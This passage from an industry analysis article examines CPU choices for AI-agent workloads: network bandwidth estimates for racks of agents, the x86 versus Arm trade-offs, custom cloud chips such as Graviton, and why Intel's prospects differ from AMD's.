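Analysts told Thomas that the network might offset some of these savings. Traffic that used to stay inside one server has to pass through cables and switches, which cost money and make the system harder to install.

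For agents like Muse, this objection is probably weak. Suppose one rack runs 32,768 of them and each calls its model every ten seconds, far more often than it would with real users. If each call sends 68,000 tokens of text, at about four bytes per token, and a one-megabyte screenshot, the rack sends about 33 gigabits a second. AMD lists a bandwidth of up to 102 terabits a second for Helion, about 3,000 times as much. AMD hasn't explained how it calculates that figure, which is planned rather than measured, but the margin is very wide.

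Suspending machines could load the network much more heavily. If each of the 32,768 machines wakes every ten minutes, loads its 8 GB of memory from storage in another rack and saves it back there afterwards, the traffic is about 7 terabits a second, more than 200 times the traffic to the models. An operator can avoid most of it by keeping the saved memory on drives in the same server. Putting the GPUs back in the same rack as the agents wouldn't help, because this traffic doesn't go to the GPUs.

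The objection is stronger for a business with a few hundred agents, because it has to spread the cost of switches, and of staff who understand them, over fewer agents. AMD's combined rack seems meant for such customers.

### The cases for x86 and Arm

Ho's reasons for choosing Turin are the practical reasons to choose x86. The chips exist in large numbers, server makers know them, and nobody has to check whether old software will run. Companies with their own Arm CPUs still buy x86 chips. Google uses EPYC hosts for some of its TPUs, its own AI chips, and Amazon is previewing a cloud service on Venice-generation chips, according to AMD. AMD and Intel are also combining their work on PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, so that developers can write for both companies' chips at once.

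Arm-based chips compete with AMD's and Intel's partly on efficiency. Nvidia's Ian Buck said that Meta gets up to twice the performance per watt from Grace, Nvidia's Arm-based CPU, on some workloads. Nvidia has an interest in promoting the chip, and the typical gain may be much smaller, but Meta's decision to deploy Grace on a large scale suggests that the gain is real for at least part of its work.

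The money a cloud company can save by designing its own chip is a stronger reason. Suppose it pays AMD $10,000 for a processor. At AMD's overall gross margin of 56%, about $5,600 of that is left after production costs. If the cloud company could have a similar chip made for the same production cost, it would recover an illustrative design cost of $500 million after about 89,000 chips. Amazon can use that many, but a small buyer never would. More than half of the computing capacity that Amazon's cloud business added in 2025 ran on its own Graviton chips, according to an Amazon executive quoted by Arm. Google and Microsoft also have their own Arm CPUs.

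Most of these companies build on Arm because Arm licenses its designs, while AMD and Intel rarely license x86 to others. A company that wants its own CPU therefore has few alternatives to Arm, even if x86 would suit its agents equally well.

AMD and Intel can't make enough CPUs to meet demand, so TechRadar was premature in calling Meta's Graviton contract a major blow to them. If AMD has already sold every chip it can produce, it doesn't lose a sale when Meta rents a core from Amazon. The contract may even help AMD's and Intel's other customers, who face less competition for the remaining chips. It runs for at least three years, according to a CNBC report that Quartz cites, and will matter more once supply catches up. Meta will then have millions of Arm cores in use and software that runs on them, so it can bargain harder over the price of AMD's next EPYC.

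### Where Intel differs from AMD

The case for x86 helps AMD more than Intel. None of Meta's four agreements is with Intel, and AMD and Arm are expected to take business from it, according to Zafar's article on the UBS forecast. Intel is also in a weaker position to sell host CPUs. AMD puts its own CPUs in its Helios racks, and Nvidia does the same in its most powerful systems, but Intel has no comparable rack of GPUs. Martin reports that Intel's new data-centre GPU was still at the customer-sample stage in October. Intel therefore depends on buyers who are free to choose their host CPU, and OpenAI chose AMD for Jalapeño, as did Google for some of its TPUs.

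Agent-side CPUs could suit Intel better, because they don't have to match any particular GPU. A rack with 46,000 small cores is a reasonable design for machines that are idle most of the time and seldom need a fast thread. Muse's software should run on it unchanged, so Meta could add Intel servers without its users noticing.

AMD and Arm both depend on TSMC to make their chips, while Intel has its own factories, so Intel is the obvious alternative for buyers who can't get enough chips from the other two. This may explain part of Intel's growth in 2026, though Intel's own shortage limits how much it can gain.
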